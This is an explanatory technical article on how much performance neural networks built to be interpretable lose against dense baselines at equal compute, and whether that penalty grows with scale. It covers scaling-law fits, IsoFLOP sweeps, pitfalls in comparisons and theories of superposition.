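# The performance cost of neural networks built to be interpretable, and how it changes with scale

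## What interpretable-by-design networks are and why they might cost something

An interpretable-by-design network is a neural network whose developers constrain its architecture or training so that people can understand its internal parts. Developers train most neural networks for performance alone, and anyone who wants to know how such a network reaches its outputs has to study it after training. A constrained network might be easier to oversee, debug and correct, but it might also perform worse. The capability penalty, often called the interpretability tax, is how much worse it performs than an ordinary network that used the same amount of computing power. The ordinary network is called the dense baseline, where "dense" means that nearly all of its internal connections are in use.

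Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, so the comparison depends on how those models work and how researchers score them.

### From text to a prediction

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the vector for "it" can take in information from an earlier noun. The other part is made of neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it, applies a simple nonlinear function (one common choice replaces negative sums with zero) and passes the result on. Training adjusts the weights in these sums, and a large model has billions of them.

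After the last layer, each position holds a vector called the hidden state, which summarizes the token and its context. The transformer uses it to score every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for what comes next. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a technical report from the company Guide Labs, write the score of a token $y$ as

$$\ell_y = h^\top W_y,$$

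where $h$ is the hidden state and $W_y$ is a learned vector for that token. The score is a plain sum of products, so if $h$ is itself a sum of parts, the score splits exactly into one contribution per part. A standard function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which the model predicts token after token of existing text. The pretraining loss measures how badly it does:

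$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x^i \mid x^{<i}).$$

The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats, after the natural logarithm, and lower is better. A model that put probability one on the right token every time would have a loss of zero. A model that always split its probability evenly among four candidates, one of them right, would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39 nats. When the loss drops by 0.1 nats, the geometric mean of the probability on the right token rises by about a tenth. Loss is only a stand-in for what users care about, but it is easy to measure and changes smoothly, and much of the research on the capability penalty relies on it.

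### Compute and scaling laws

Loss means little without the effort behind it. Researchers count that effort in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. For an ordinary transformer, Madsen and colleagues count

$$6P + 12LdN$$

The compute needed to train a network, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), can be estimated per training token as the sum of two terms. The first is $6P$, where $P$ is the number of parameters (the weights, excluding the token lookup table). Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model predicts and about four more when training works out how to adjust it. The second term covers attention and is proportional to $LdN$, where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ the length of the vectors and $N$ the length of the text. Steerling-8B, the largest model in Guide Labs' report, has about 8 billion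 parameters and was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The first term alone gives about 6.5 × 10²² FLOPs, and the reported total is 7.6 × 10²².

A developer can spend a fixed amount of compute on a larger network or on more text. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from such choices. Madsen and colleagues use a common form, which Hoffmann and colleagues applied to language models in 2022:

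$$\mathcal{L} \approx \mathcal{L}_\infty + A\,P^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the network grows, and the third shrinks as the amount of training text grows. As both grow without limit, the predicted loss approaches $\mathcal{L}_\infty$, the irreducible loss. The constants have no theoretical values, so researchers estimate them by training a set of smaller models and fitting the formula to their losses.

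A simpler law relates the best achievable loss directly to compute, as $\mathcal{L}^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha_L}$. For their ordinary transformer, Madsen and colleagues fitted an exponent of −0.060, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 13 percent. Because loss falls this slowly, small differences in it matter. On this curve, a network whose loss is 3 percent above the baseline's would need about 1.6 times the compute to catch up.

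### Why ordinary networks are hard to read

Developers choose a neural network's architecture and training rule, and training finds the weights. Nothing in this procedure gives a weight or a neuron a meaning. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the result as a dense web in which each neuron connects to thousands of others.

The number of connections is a greater obstacle because a single neuron often has more than one function. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to web servers). Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

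The things a polysemantic neuron responds to may have no hidden feature in common. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied a neuron in an image-recognition network that fired for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They generated images that excite the neuron and found whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no subtle shared feature. They also explain why polysemantic neurons make a network so much harder to understand. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can consider individually.

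A leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is Korean", that the network represents as a direction in its vector space. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at right angles to each other, but a network can store more features if it lets their directions overlap.

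Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this in a very small case. They trained a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave each of the two most important features its own direction and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so the features interfere: one at full strength also registers at about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. But rare features are seldom active together, and a nonlinear function can filter out some of the interference, so the network may do better storing five features with interference than two without it. Because five directions cannot all line up with two neurons,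 each neuron partly represents several features.

On this account, a polysemantic neuron can be a sign that the network is using its space well and, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, is not necessarily a failure of training. This is the first hint that making a network readable might reduce its performance. However, Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear what to generalize from their toy networks to real ones, and superposition is not the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons.

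Even if each neuron has one clear meaning, a reader still needs to know how the neurons work together. A circuit is the small set of units and connections in a network that performs one task. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes a circuit in a model of Python code that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects that a quotation mark of either kind has occurred, another registers which kind, and an attention head carries that information to the end of the string. To test such circuits, the researchers froze every unit outside the circuit at its average value, and the model could still do the task. When they instead removed the circuit and left everything else intact, performance collapsed.

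### Explaining afterwards or constraining beforehand

Researchers usually respond to an unreadable network with post-hoc interpretability methods, which try to explain an ordinary network after training. A probe, for instance, is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the network's hidden states. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. These methods leave the original network unchanged, so they do not reduce its capability.

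It is less certain how well post-hoc methods explain a network. A probe can show that information is present in the hidden state, but not that the network uses it. An autoencoder reproduces the hidden states only approximately. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch between explanation and computation a fidelity gap. It grants that researchers can narrow the gap by altering an internal component and watching the output, but the findings tend to be so fine-grained that they are hard to combine into an account of the whole model. Madsen and colleagues go further, arguing that post-hoc methods look for structure that training did not encourage the network to form. They cite a 2026 result by Korznikov and colleagues in which random autoencoders matched trained ones on some standard tests. Guide Labs has an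 interest in this argument because it builds networks designed to be interpretable. OpenAI is more reserved and describes its own constrained networks as a complement to post-hoc analysis.

The alternative is to impose the structure during training. By the survey's test, a network is interpretable by design only if it uses its readable parts to compute the output, so that changing them changes the output. A separate diagram that only describes the network would not meet this test.

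Old and simple models pass this test easily. A generalized additive model, for example, predicts with

$$\hat{y} = b + g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_n(x_n),$$

with a constant $b$ and a separate curve $g_i$ for every input $x_i$. Anyone can plot the curves and read off what each input contributes. But suppose that the inputs record whether "not", "good" and "bad" occur in a film review. The model must give "not" a single contribution, whatever the other words are, and so it cannot express that "not" turns "good" into criticism and "bad" into mild praise. The form that makes the model readable also rules out the right answer.

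The general worry about interpretable-by-design networks is that the constraint rules out some networks that training could otherwise have reached. The best remaining network can at most equal the best of the full set. Training does not reliably find the best network in either set, however, so this reasoning shows only that a penalty is possible, not how large it would be. If ordinary networks gain a lot from superposition, a network that has to keep its features apart will probably need to be larger to represent the same features.

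The loss in performance may also depend on how interpretable the developer wants the network to be. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues want circuits that people can follow down to individual weights. Madsen and colleagues want answers to specified questions about an output, such as which concepts contributed to it and by how much, and explicitly do not claim that the entire model is understandable.

A constraint can act in three places:

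- On the weights, developers can force most of them to be exactly zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others.
- On the units inside the layers, developers can replace the standard neuron with one that favours single meanings, although *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) reports that one such replacement, the softmax linear unit, made other neurons in the network less interpretable.
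- On the route to the output, developers can insert a concept module, a layer that expresses the hidden state as a sum of labelled and learned concepts before the model scores its candidate tokens.

Gao, Meng and colleagues divide the field more finely, into five design principles, and name a drawback for each, usually reduced expressive power or more difficult training. They also argue that recent large models show a network can be interpretable and still perform well. Whether a particular design reduces performance therefore has to be measured.

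### The question in two parts

Measuring the capability penalty means finding how large it is when the constrained network and its dense baseline use equal compute, and whether it grows or shrinks as both get larger. A developer of the largest models needs both answers, because nearly all the experiments use networks far smaller than the ones it sells. If a constrained network needs twice the compute to match its dense baseline at every size, a small experiment is enough to predict the compute needed at large scale. If the factor starts at two and doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, it reaches 64 after five such increases, and the small experiment would greatly underestimate it. If the factor shrinks with scale, the small experiment would make a worthwhile method look hopeless.

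The two best-known estimates of the performance cost are far apart. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's networks whose weights are mostly zero need 100 to 1000 times as much compute to train and run as dense networks of comparable capability. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the company's web summary of its technical report, reports that adding a concept module lowers performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models scale.

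## How the capability penalty is measured at fixed compute

OpenAI expresses the capability penalty as a ratio of compute, whereas Guide Labs expresses it as a shift in the fitted curves that relate loss to compute. Readers who know the shape of the curves can convert one figure into the other, but a small change in that shape greatly changes the result.

### The loss gap and the compute multiplier

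Suppose that the dense baseline's best loss at compute $C$ follows a power law with a floor, and that the constrained network follows another:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + a\,C^{-\alpha}, \qquad L'(C) = L'_\infty + a'\,C^{-\alpha'}.$$

In each law, the floor is the irreducible loss, the coefficient sets the curve's height above the floor, and the exponent sets how quickly the curve falls. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026) uses a law of this form to compare transformer designs.

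The simplest measure of the penalty is the loss gap at equal compute, $L'(C) - L(C)$. It takes only two training runs to estimate, but a developer pays for compute, and a gap in nats has no obvious price. The compute multiplier at equal loss is closer to what the developer needs. To find it, solve each law for the compute that reaches a given loss $\ell$ and take the ratio:

$$m(\ell) = \frac{C'(\ell)}{C(\ell)} = \frac{\left(\dfrac{a'}{\ell - L'_\infty}\right)^{1/\alpha'}}{\left(\dfrac{a}{\ell - L_\infty}\right)^{1/\alpha}}.$$

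On a plot of loss against compute, the loss gap is the vertical distance between the two curves, and the multiplier comes from the horizontal distance. (Chen and colleagues study improvements, so they use the inverse ratio.) How the multiplier changes with scale depends on which constants the constraint alters.

If the constraint raises only the coefficient, so that both laws have the same floor and the same exponent, $\ell$ cancels and

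$$m = \left(\frac{a'}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

The constrained network then needs the same multiple of its baseline's compute to reach a given loss, whatever the scale. But the loss gap at equal compute, $(a'-a)\,C^{-\alpha}$, shrinks towards zero as compute grows, as *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) also derives for a pair of language-model designs. A shrinking loss gap is therefore not evidence that this multiple is falling.

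Chen and colleagues measured a constraint that behaves much like this but is unrelated to interpretability. One of their transformers runs a block of layers twice with the same weights, while its counterpart uses separate weights for each pass. The transformer with shared weights needed 1.08 times as much compute to match its counterpart at 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and 1.06 times as much at 10²⁰.

A constraint could also lower the exponent. With equal floors, the constrained network matches a baseline trained with compute $C$ when its own compute $C'$ satisfies $a'C'^{-\alpha'} = aC^{-\alpha}$. Solving for $C'$ and dividing by $C$ gives

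$$m(C) = \left(\frac{a'}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha'} C^{\,\alpha/\alpha' - 1}.$$

When $\alpha'$ is below $\alpha$, the multiplier grows without limit as compute increases. With $\alpha = 0.06$ and $\alpha' = 0.05$, it grows as $C^{0.2}$, or about 1.6 times for each tenfold increase in compute and ten times over five tenfold increases. When $\alpha'$ is above $\alpha$, the multiplier falls and the constrained network eventually overtakes its baseline. Madsen and colleagues describe their concept module as shifting the exponents by a small, fixed amount, but by this formula even a fixed shift makes the multiplier rise or fall with scale, depending on the shift's sign.

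Chen and colleagues note the conventional wisdom that a change of architecture usually alters only the constants, but they found an exception when they compared a standard transformer with one that starts shallow and gains layers partway through training. The standard transformer needed 1.30 times the compute of the growing one at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and 1.55 times at 10²⁰. From a fit on a second dataset, they project 2.7 times at 10²⁵. A constant multiplier is a reasonable first guess for an interpretability constraint, but researchers need to check it over a range of compute budgets.

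The worst case for a developer is a constraint that raises the loss floor from $L_\infty$ to $L'_\infty$. The dense baseline reaches $L'_\infty$ with the finite compute $\left(a/(L'_\infty - L_\infty)\right)^{1/\alpha}$, while the constrained network only approaches it. The compute multiplier therefore goes to infinity as the target loss falls towards $L'_\infty$, and no amount of compute gets the constrained network below that loss.

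### What a small loss gap costs in compute

If loss follows a pure power law in compute, with no floor, a network whose loss is $r$ times the baseline's at equal compute needs $r^{1/\alpha}$ times the compute to match it. Madsen and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.06 for their ordinary transformer, which makes $1/\alpha$ about 16.7. With that exponent, a network whose loss is 1 percent higher needs about 1.18 times the compute, and one whose loss is 5 percent higher needs about 2.25 times. A network that needs 100 times the compute has a loss only 32 percent higher.

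Now suppose the baseline has an irreducible loss, or floor, of 1.8 nats and an exponent of 0.24 on the loss above it. These round, illustrative numbers give the new curve the same slope as the floorless one at a loss of 2.4 nats. Suppose again that the constraint changes only the coefficient. At 2.4 nats, the baseline is 0.6 nats above the floor, so a 1 percent gap (0.024 nats) is 4 percent of the loss above the floor. The multiplier is $1.04^{1/0.24}$, or 1.18, as before. When the baseline reaches 2.0 nats, it is only 0.2 nats above the floor, so a 1 percent gap is 10 percent of the loss above the floor and the multiplier is 1.49.

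| Baseline loss (nats) | Constrained loss at equal compute | Multiplier, no floor | Multiplier, floor at 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1% higher | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| 2.4 | 5% higher | 2.25 | 2.14 |
| 2.0 | 1% higher | 1.18 | 1.49 |
| 2.0 | 5% higher | 2.25 | 5.42 |

A fit to small networks may not distinguish these situations. Suppose the constraint leaves the coefficient and exponent unchanged but raises the loss floor from 1.8 to 1.9 nats. At a loss of 2.4 nats, the multiplier is again 2.14, the same as for a constraint that multiplies the required compute by 2.14 at every scale. Yet with about 1,700 times more compute, the dense baseline would reach 1.9 nats, which the constrained network cannot reach with any amount of compute.

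Researchers therefore need a good estimate of the floor, and they rarely have one. *Skaling* (2026) reports that fits of the usual formula identify the floor only weakly, because the other coefficients shift to compensate for changes in it. Fitting differences between runs, so that the floor cancels, cut the error of far extrapolations from 2.46 to 0.79 percent on one dataset and from 5.17 to 3.67 percent on another. On the floorless curve above, a 2.46 percent error in the loss is equivalent to a factor of 1.5 in compute, as large as some of the penalties these fits are meant to detect. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the usual formula predicted large runs less accurately the further their compute was from that of the fitted runs. When Madsen and colleagues extrapolated from small networks to Steerling-8B, a law without a floor missed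 the measured loss by 0.47 nats and one with a floor missed it by 0.11. Even 0.11 nats is about 4 percent of that loss, equivalent to roughly a factor of two in compute on the floorless curve.

### The IsoFLOP sweep

This assumes that each curve shows the lowest loss a network can reach with its compute. Finding that loss takes more than one training run per budget, because nobody knows in advance how best to divide the compute between network size and training text. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) introduced the usual method, the IsoFLOP ("equal FLOPs") sweep.

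"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOPs. At each budget, it trained networks of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters. Training takes roughly six FLOPs per parameter for each token, so a larger network trains on less text within the same budget. With 10²⁰ FLOPs, for example, a network of one billion parameters can train on about 17 billion tokens, and one of half a billion on about 33 billion. The paper also matched the schedule that lowers the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) to the length of each run.

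Hoffmann and colleagues next plotted final loss against network size, with one curve per compute budget. Each curve is U-shaped because the smallest networks are too small to use the text well and the largest were trained on too little text. The researchers fitted a parabola to each curve, with size on a logarithmic scale, and took its lowest point as the best size for that budget. They then fitted a power law, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes, through the nine best sizes. The best size grew as compute to the power 0.49 and the best amount of text as compute to the power 0.51, so a developer with more compute should increase both by about the same factor.

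To measure a capability penalty, researchers run the full sweep of model sizes for both the dense baseline and the constrained network. The lowest loss at each compute budget gives $L(C)$ for the baseline and $L'(C)$ for the constrained network. Each network needs its own sweep because the constraint may change which model size is best. Chen and colleagues found an optimum of 5 training tokens per parameter for their standard transformer and 7 to 8 for the ones that grow during training. *ArchSpace* (2026), a protocol for recording research on language-model architectures, sets five budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs and counts a design as an improvement only if its curve of best losses lies on the frontier.

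The method can work for unusual networks. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) applied it to networks whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses, with budgets up to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. The fitted curve predicted a loss of 2.74 nats for a run with ten times more compute, and the run reached 2.76.

The parabola is only an approximation. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) traces systematic biases to asymmetric valleys and to sets of sizes that are not centred on the lowest point. (Chinchilla is the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their predictions.) A bias that multiplies every best size by the same factor shifts the fitted line without changing its slope, but a bias that drifts as the budget grows changes the slope too. This matters when judging whether a penalty grows with scale.

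Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted the full formula, including its floor, to all their runs at once. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to replicate that fit from the published plots and found that the optimizer had stopped too early. The reported confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 experiments, while the original team had probably run fewer than 500. The corrected fit agreed with the results of the other methods, so the advice on model size and amount of training text still held. But estimates of the difference between two families of networks should have wide error bars, because even a prominent paper can get the constants wrong for one family.

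### Comparisons that mislead

Even good curves give the wrong penalty if the comparison is unfair. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026), written for high-energy physics researchers, frames the comparison as finding which architecture reaches the lowest loss under a fixed budget of some resource. Fixing a different resource can change which architecture comes out best.

Comparisons often match parameters instead of compute. Chen and colleagues give the example of looped transformers, which run the same layers several times. Prairie and colleagues found that a looped network had a lower loss than an ordinary one with the same number of parameters and the same training text. But each loop adds arithmetic without adding parameters, so the looped network had used more compute. When Schwethelm and colleagues chose model size and the amount of data together to make the best use of compute, more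 looping made the results worse.

Matching parameters or tokens instead of compute can make an interpretable network's penalty look larger or smaller than it is. Guide Labs' concept module makes up about 89 percent of the parameters in its smallest models, so matching total parameters there would leave the constrained network with a tiny transformer and exaggerate the penalty. Matching tokens tends to understate the penalty. If a constraint adds 10 percent to the arithmetic per token, training the constrained network on the same text as its baseline takes 10 percent more compute, so the compute multiplier is 1.1 even if the two reach the same loss.

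Compute can mean either the theoretical number of operations or the time the hardware takes. Chen and colleagues checked both. In one set of small runs on eight Nvidia H100 processors, training took 6.49 minutes for a plain transformer and 6.54 minutes for a modified one, so the theoretical count is a fair guide for a change of that kind. It is much less reliable for networks whose weights are mostly zero. Graphics processors multiply numbers in regular blocks, and Gao and colleagues at OpenAI explain that zeros scattered through a matrix break up this pattern. Their sparsest networks keep about one weight in a thousand but run nowhere near a thousand times faster. Counting only the multiplications that involve a nonzero weight would therefore make the penalty look far smaller than it is when compute is measured by hardware time.

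Tuning is harder for readers to check. Training depends on settings such as the learning rate, and a network does badly with settings chosen for a different one. Chen and colleagues took the settings they had tuned for a standard transformer and applied them to a slightly modified version. This raised the loss by only 0.0078 nats at one small size, but across the full range of sizes it erased the improvement in the scaling exponent that they had found when they tuned the modified version separately. Poor tuning of the constrained network can therefore exaggerate the penalty, while poor tuning of the baseline can hide it. *ArchSpace* includes a setup in which the new design uses the baseline's size, token count and learning rate, which is reasonable for a near copy but much less so for a network with a very different structure. Gao and colleagues searched for the best learning rate in every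 experiment.

The baseline's balance between network size and amount of training text also needs care. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that following Hoffmann and colleagues' balance, instead of the older rule that favoured larger networks and less text, would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and by a factor of 4 at the scale of Google's much larger PaLM. If a dense baseline followed the old rule and a constrained network followed the new one, a true twofold compute penalty would nearly disappear at GPT-2's scale and look like a twofold advantage at PaLM's.

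Training compute also excludes the compute needed to run the finished model. Suppose a constrained network needs twice the training compute to match its baseline. Running it takes no more compute than running the baseline if it caught up by training on twice as much text, but about twice as much per token if it caught up by having twice as many parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter minimizes only the training loss for a given training budget, and that developers deliberately train small models on far more text so that they take less compute to run.

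Some constraints require extra compute and human work before training starts. Guide Labs had another model label over a trillion tokens with concepts to supervise its concept module, but its formula for counting FLOPs leaves out this labelling. The omission may be minor. A labelling model with, say, one billion parameters would use about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs on a trillion tokens, under 3 percent of the compute used to train Steerling-8B, and a developer could reuse the labels for later models. The comparison should still include the labelling compute and the human work of building a concept library.

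Comparisons with other developers' models are the least reliable, because the training data differ as well. Chen and colleagues' largest growing transformer matched an estimated benchmark score of the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, a model from 2020, with roughly 20 times less compute. Compared with their own standard transformer, trained on the same data, the compute advantage at that budget was 1.8 times. They call the larger figure indicative, not a controlled comparison. Guide Labs reports that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark score of open models that used 2 to 16 times more compute. That result is useful to a customer choosing between models, but better training data could have offset a substantial capability penalty.

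Finally, loss is an average over all text, so two networks with equal losses may differ in particular skills. Gao and colleagues found that the tokens their sparse networks predict badly are largely the ones that dense networks also predict badly. This is some evidence that the penalty is not concentrated in a few skills, though their networks saw only Python code. Madsen and colleagues cite a study of diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one, where the ranking by loss did not match the ranking on practical tasks. The choice of measure can also change the multiplier when the ranking stays the same. Chen and colleagues' growing transformer had a 1.8-fold advantage over the standard one when measured by loss, but a 2.5- to 3.5-fold advantage when they compared the compute at which each design's fitted curve reached the benchmark scores of various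 GPT-3 models.

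## Why readable structure can reduce capability, and why it might not

How the compute multiplier changes with scale depends on whether a constraint alters the coefficient, the exponent or the floor of the loss curve. Theories of how networks store and compute features give some guidance on which it alters. Most concern superposition, so their implications depend on whether the constraint removes it.

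### What a network loses without superposition

The smallest case that Elhage and colleagues studied has two features and one dimension. Suppose each feature is active with probability $p$, takes a value spread evenly between 0 and 1 when active, and is zero otherwise. The network has to compress both values into a single number and then recover them. If it uses the dimension only for the first feature, it recovers that feature perfectly, but its best estimate of the second is the average, which leaves an expected squared error of $p/3 - p^2/4$.

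The network can instead store the difference, $h = x_1 - x_2$, and read the first feature as $\max(h, 0)$ and the second as $\max(-h, 0)$. Both readings are exact unless both features are active, which happens with probability $p^2$, and the expected error is $p^2/3$. Sharing gives a lower error whenever $p$ is below 4/7. At $p = 0.01$, its error is about a hundredth of the error without sharing.

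The same reasoning applies to $n$ features in $d$ dimensions. A network that gives every feature its own dimension can keep only $d$ of them. If 10,000 features are equally useful when active and their frequencies are proportional to 1/rank, roughly like word frequencies, a network with 1,000 dimensions would keep the 1,000 most common features and miss 24 percent of all feature occurrences. Doubling the dimensions would reduce this to 16 percent, and the network would need 10,000 dimensions to represent every feature.

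Superposition lets the smaller network keep more of the rare features, but causes some interference between features. Elhage and colleagues borrow a limit from compressed sensing, the study of recovering mostly-zero vectors from a few measurements. It allows at most on the order of $1/(p \log(1/p))$ features per dimension, where $p$ is the fraction of the time each feature is active. Ignoring the unknown constant, that is about 4 features per dimension when each is active a tenth of the time and about 72,000 when each is active once in a million tokens. Language models do store information about people whose names are that rare. If larger networks mainly add rarer features, the benefit of superposition should grow with scale, and so should the performance lost by removing it. Elhage and colleagues leave open whether superposition would instead disappear in a large enough network.

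How much extra compute a network needs when it stores fewer features per dimension depends on its architecture. If a network without superposition needs every layer to be $k$ times wider, its ordinary weight matrices have $k^2$ times as many entries. But a mixture-of-experts network divides its neurons into blocks and runs only a few blocks for each token, so it can have many more neurons for the same amount of arithmetic. Elhage and colleagues point out that if inactive neurons took no compute at all, a developer could split each shared neuron into dedicated ones without adding compute. They therefore expect less superposition in mixture-of-experts networks. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) found no direct test of this prediction in their survey of the field, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

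### Computing with shared neurons

A network also has to compute new features from the ones it has stored, such as the logical AND of "this is Python code" and "this is inside a string". A single neuron can compute this as $\max(x_1 + x_2 - 1,\, 0)$, and such a neuron is easy to read. But 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and computing every AND this way takes one neuron per pair.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction that needs far fewer neurons when there are many features. Each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are active. Averaging all the neurons connected to both features in a pair estimates the AND of that pair. Few features are active at once, so other pairs seldom activate the same neurons, and averaging reduces the remaining error. *On the Complexity of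 Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a lower bound on the number of neurons any construction needs.

| What the network computes | Source of the bound | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| All pairwise ANDs of $n$ features | One neuron per pair | $n(n-1)/2$ |
| The same, with each input feature in its own dimension | Hänni and colleagues | $\tilde{O}(1/\varepsilon^2)$ |
| The same, with input features in superposition | Hänni and colleagues | $\tilde{O}(\sqrt{n}/\varepsilon^2)$ |
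| A logical circuit of width $n$ and polynomial depth | Hänni and colleagues | $\tilde{O}(n^{2/3}k^2)$ per layer |
| Any chosen list of $M$ pairwise ANDs | Adler and Shavit, lower bound | $\Omega(\sqrt{M \log M})$ |
| The same | Adler and Shavit, construction | $O(\sqrt{M}\,\log M)$ |

$O$ marks an upper bound and $\Omega$ a lower bound, each up to a constant factor, and the tilde hides powers of logarithms. $\varepsilon$ is the largest allowed error, and $k$ is the maximum number of features active at once. Hänni and colleagues hold $k$ fixed for the pairwise ANDs. Their circuit construction doubles the circuit's depth and fails on a negligible fraction of inputs. The last two rows assume at most two active inputs and a fixed number of layers, and the lower bound also assumes a fixed number of bits per weight.

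The lower bound comes from counting the bits needed to specify what a network computes. If a network can be set to compute any list of $M$ ANDs, its weights must specify the list, which takes at least on the order of $M \log M$ bits. A layer of $d$ neurons has only about $d^2$ weights, so it can compute at most on the order of $d^2/\log d$ features. Hänni and colleagues can go below the lower bound because computing all pairs is a single fixed task, with no list to specify. Storing $M$ features without computing them takes only $O(\log M)$ dimensions.

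These bounds describe what happens as the number of features becomes very large, and they provide little information about networks of realistic size. When each input feature has its own dimension, the bound omits a factor of $\log^8 n$. With a million features, base-2 logarithms and a constant of one, that factor is $2.5 \times 10^{10}$. At an error of 0.1, the construction would use $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ neurons, five times as many as a network with one neuron for each pair of features.

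Training also does not necessarily find such solutions. Shi and colleagues review a dispute over an experiment by Braun and colleagues (2025), who trained 50 neurons to apply a simple nonlinear function to each of 100 features. The network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the others, which looked like computation in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to an unintended mixing of features in the task, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained on the task without the mixing. With squared error as the loss, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. When they penalized large errors more heavily, each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Language models train on yet another loss, so it is uncertain how much they compute in superposition and how much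 they would lose without it.

Superposition saves many neurons, but the counting argument implies that it can save hardly any nonzero weights. A readable network with a separate neuron for each of $M$ ANDs has only two nonzero input weights per neuron, or $2M$ in total. Recording which inputs they connect to takes on the order of $M \log M$ bits, about the same as the lower bound. On hardware that also multiplies by the zeros, $M$ neurons with $n$ inputs each take about $Mn$ multiplications, and the penalty for readability grows almost in proportion to $n$. Hardware that skipped the zeros would remove most of this penalty.

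An experiment by Kong and colleagues (2026), which Shi and colleagues describe in their survey, fits this reasoning. Kong's team split neurons into sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed. On small logical tasks, the neurons became less polysemantic and accuracy rose, with the largest gains where each neuron had been handling many features. The same change improved some image classifiers, but the survey reports no such test on a language model.

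### What superposition does to the scaling exponent

In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined how loss falls as a network gets wider. They used a version of Elhage and colleagues' toy network with up to 10,240 features, and gave the $i$-th most common feature a frequency proportional to $i^{-\gamma}$. They controlled the amount of superposition, without changing the data, by adjusting how strongly training shrinks or enlarges the weights.

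With weak superposition, the network represents roughly the $d$ most common features, and the loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest. For $\gamma$ above 1 this gives

$$L_{\text{weak}} \propto d^{-(\gamma - 1)}.$$

With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between their directions. When many directions share $d$ dimensions, their squared overlaps average about $1/d$, so the loss falls as $1/d$ for a wide range of frequencies. If the frequencies are very uneven, the loss falls faster. Liu and colleagues summarize their measurements as

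$$L_{\text{strong}} \propto d^{-\max\{1,\; 2(\gamma - 1)\}}.$$

The exponent under strong superposition is therefore at least twice the exponent under weak superposition. If $\gamma$ is 1.2, the exponent is 1 under strong superposition and 0.2 under weak superposition. To match a superposed network of width $d$, a network without superposition would need a width proportional to at least $d^2$, or to $d^5$ when $\gamma$ is 1.2. Adler and Shavit's lower bound also gives a roughly quadratic relation, but from different assumptions.

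We can roughly convert this into compute using Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, in which the exponents for network size and amount of text are nearly equal. If both exponents are $a$ and compute is divided optimally between network size and text, the loss above the floor falls as $C^{-a/2}$. If removing superposition halves the exponent for network size and changes nothing else, the loss falls as $C^{-a/3}$. The compute multiplier then grows as $C^{1/2}$, or about 3.2 times for each tenfold increase in compute. After five such increases, it would be more than 300 times larger. This assumes that the layers are ordinary dense ones and that the whole network-size term comes from limited room for features.

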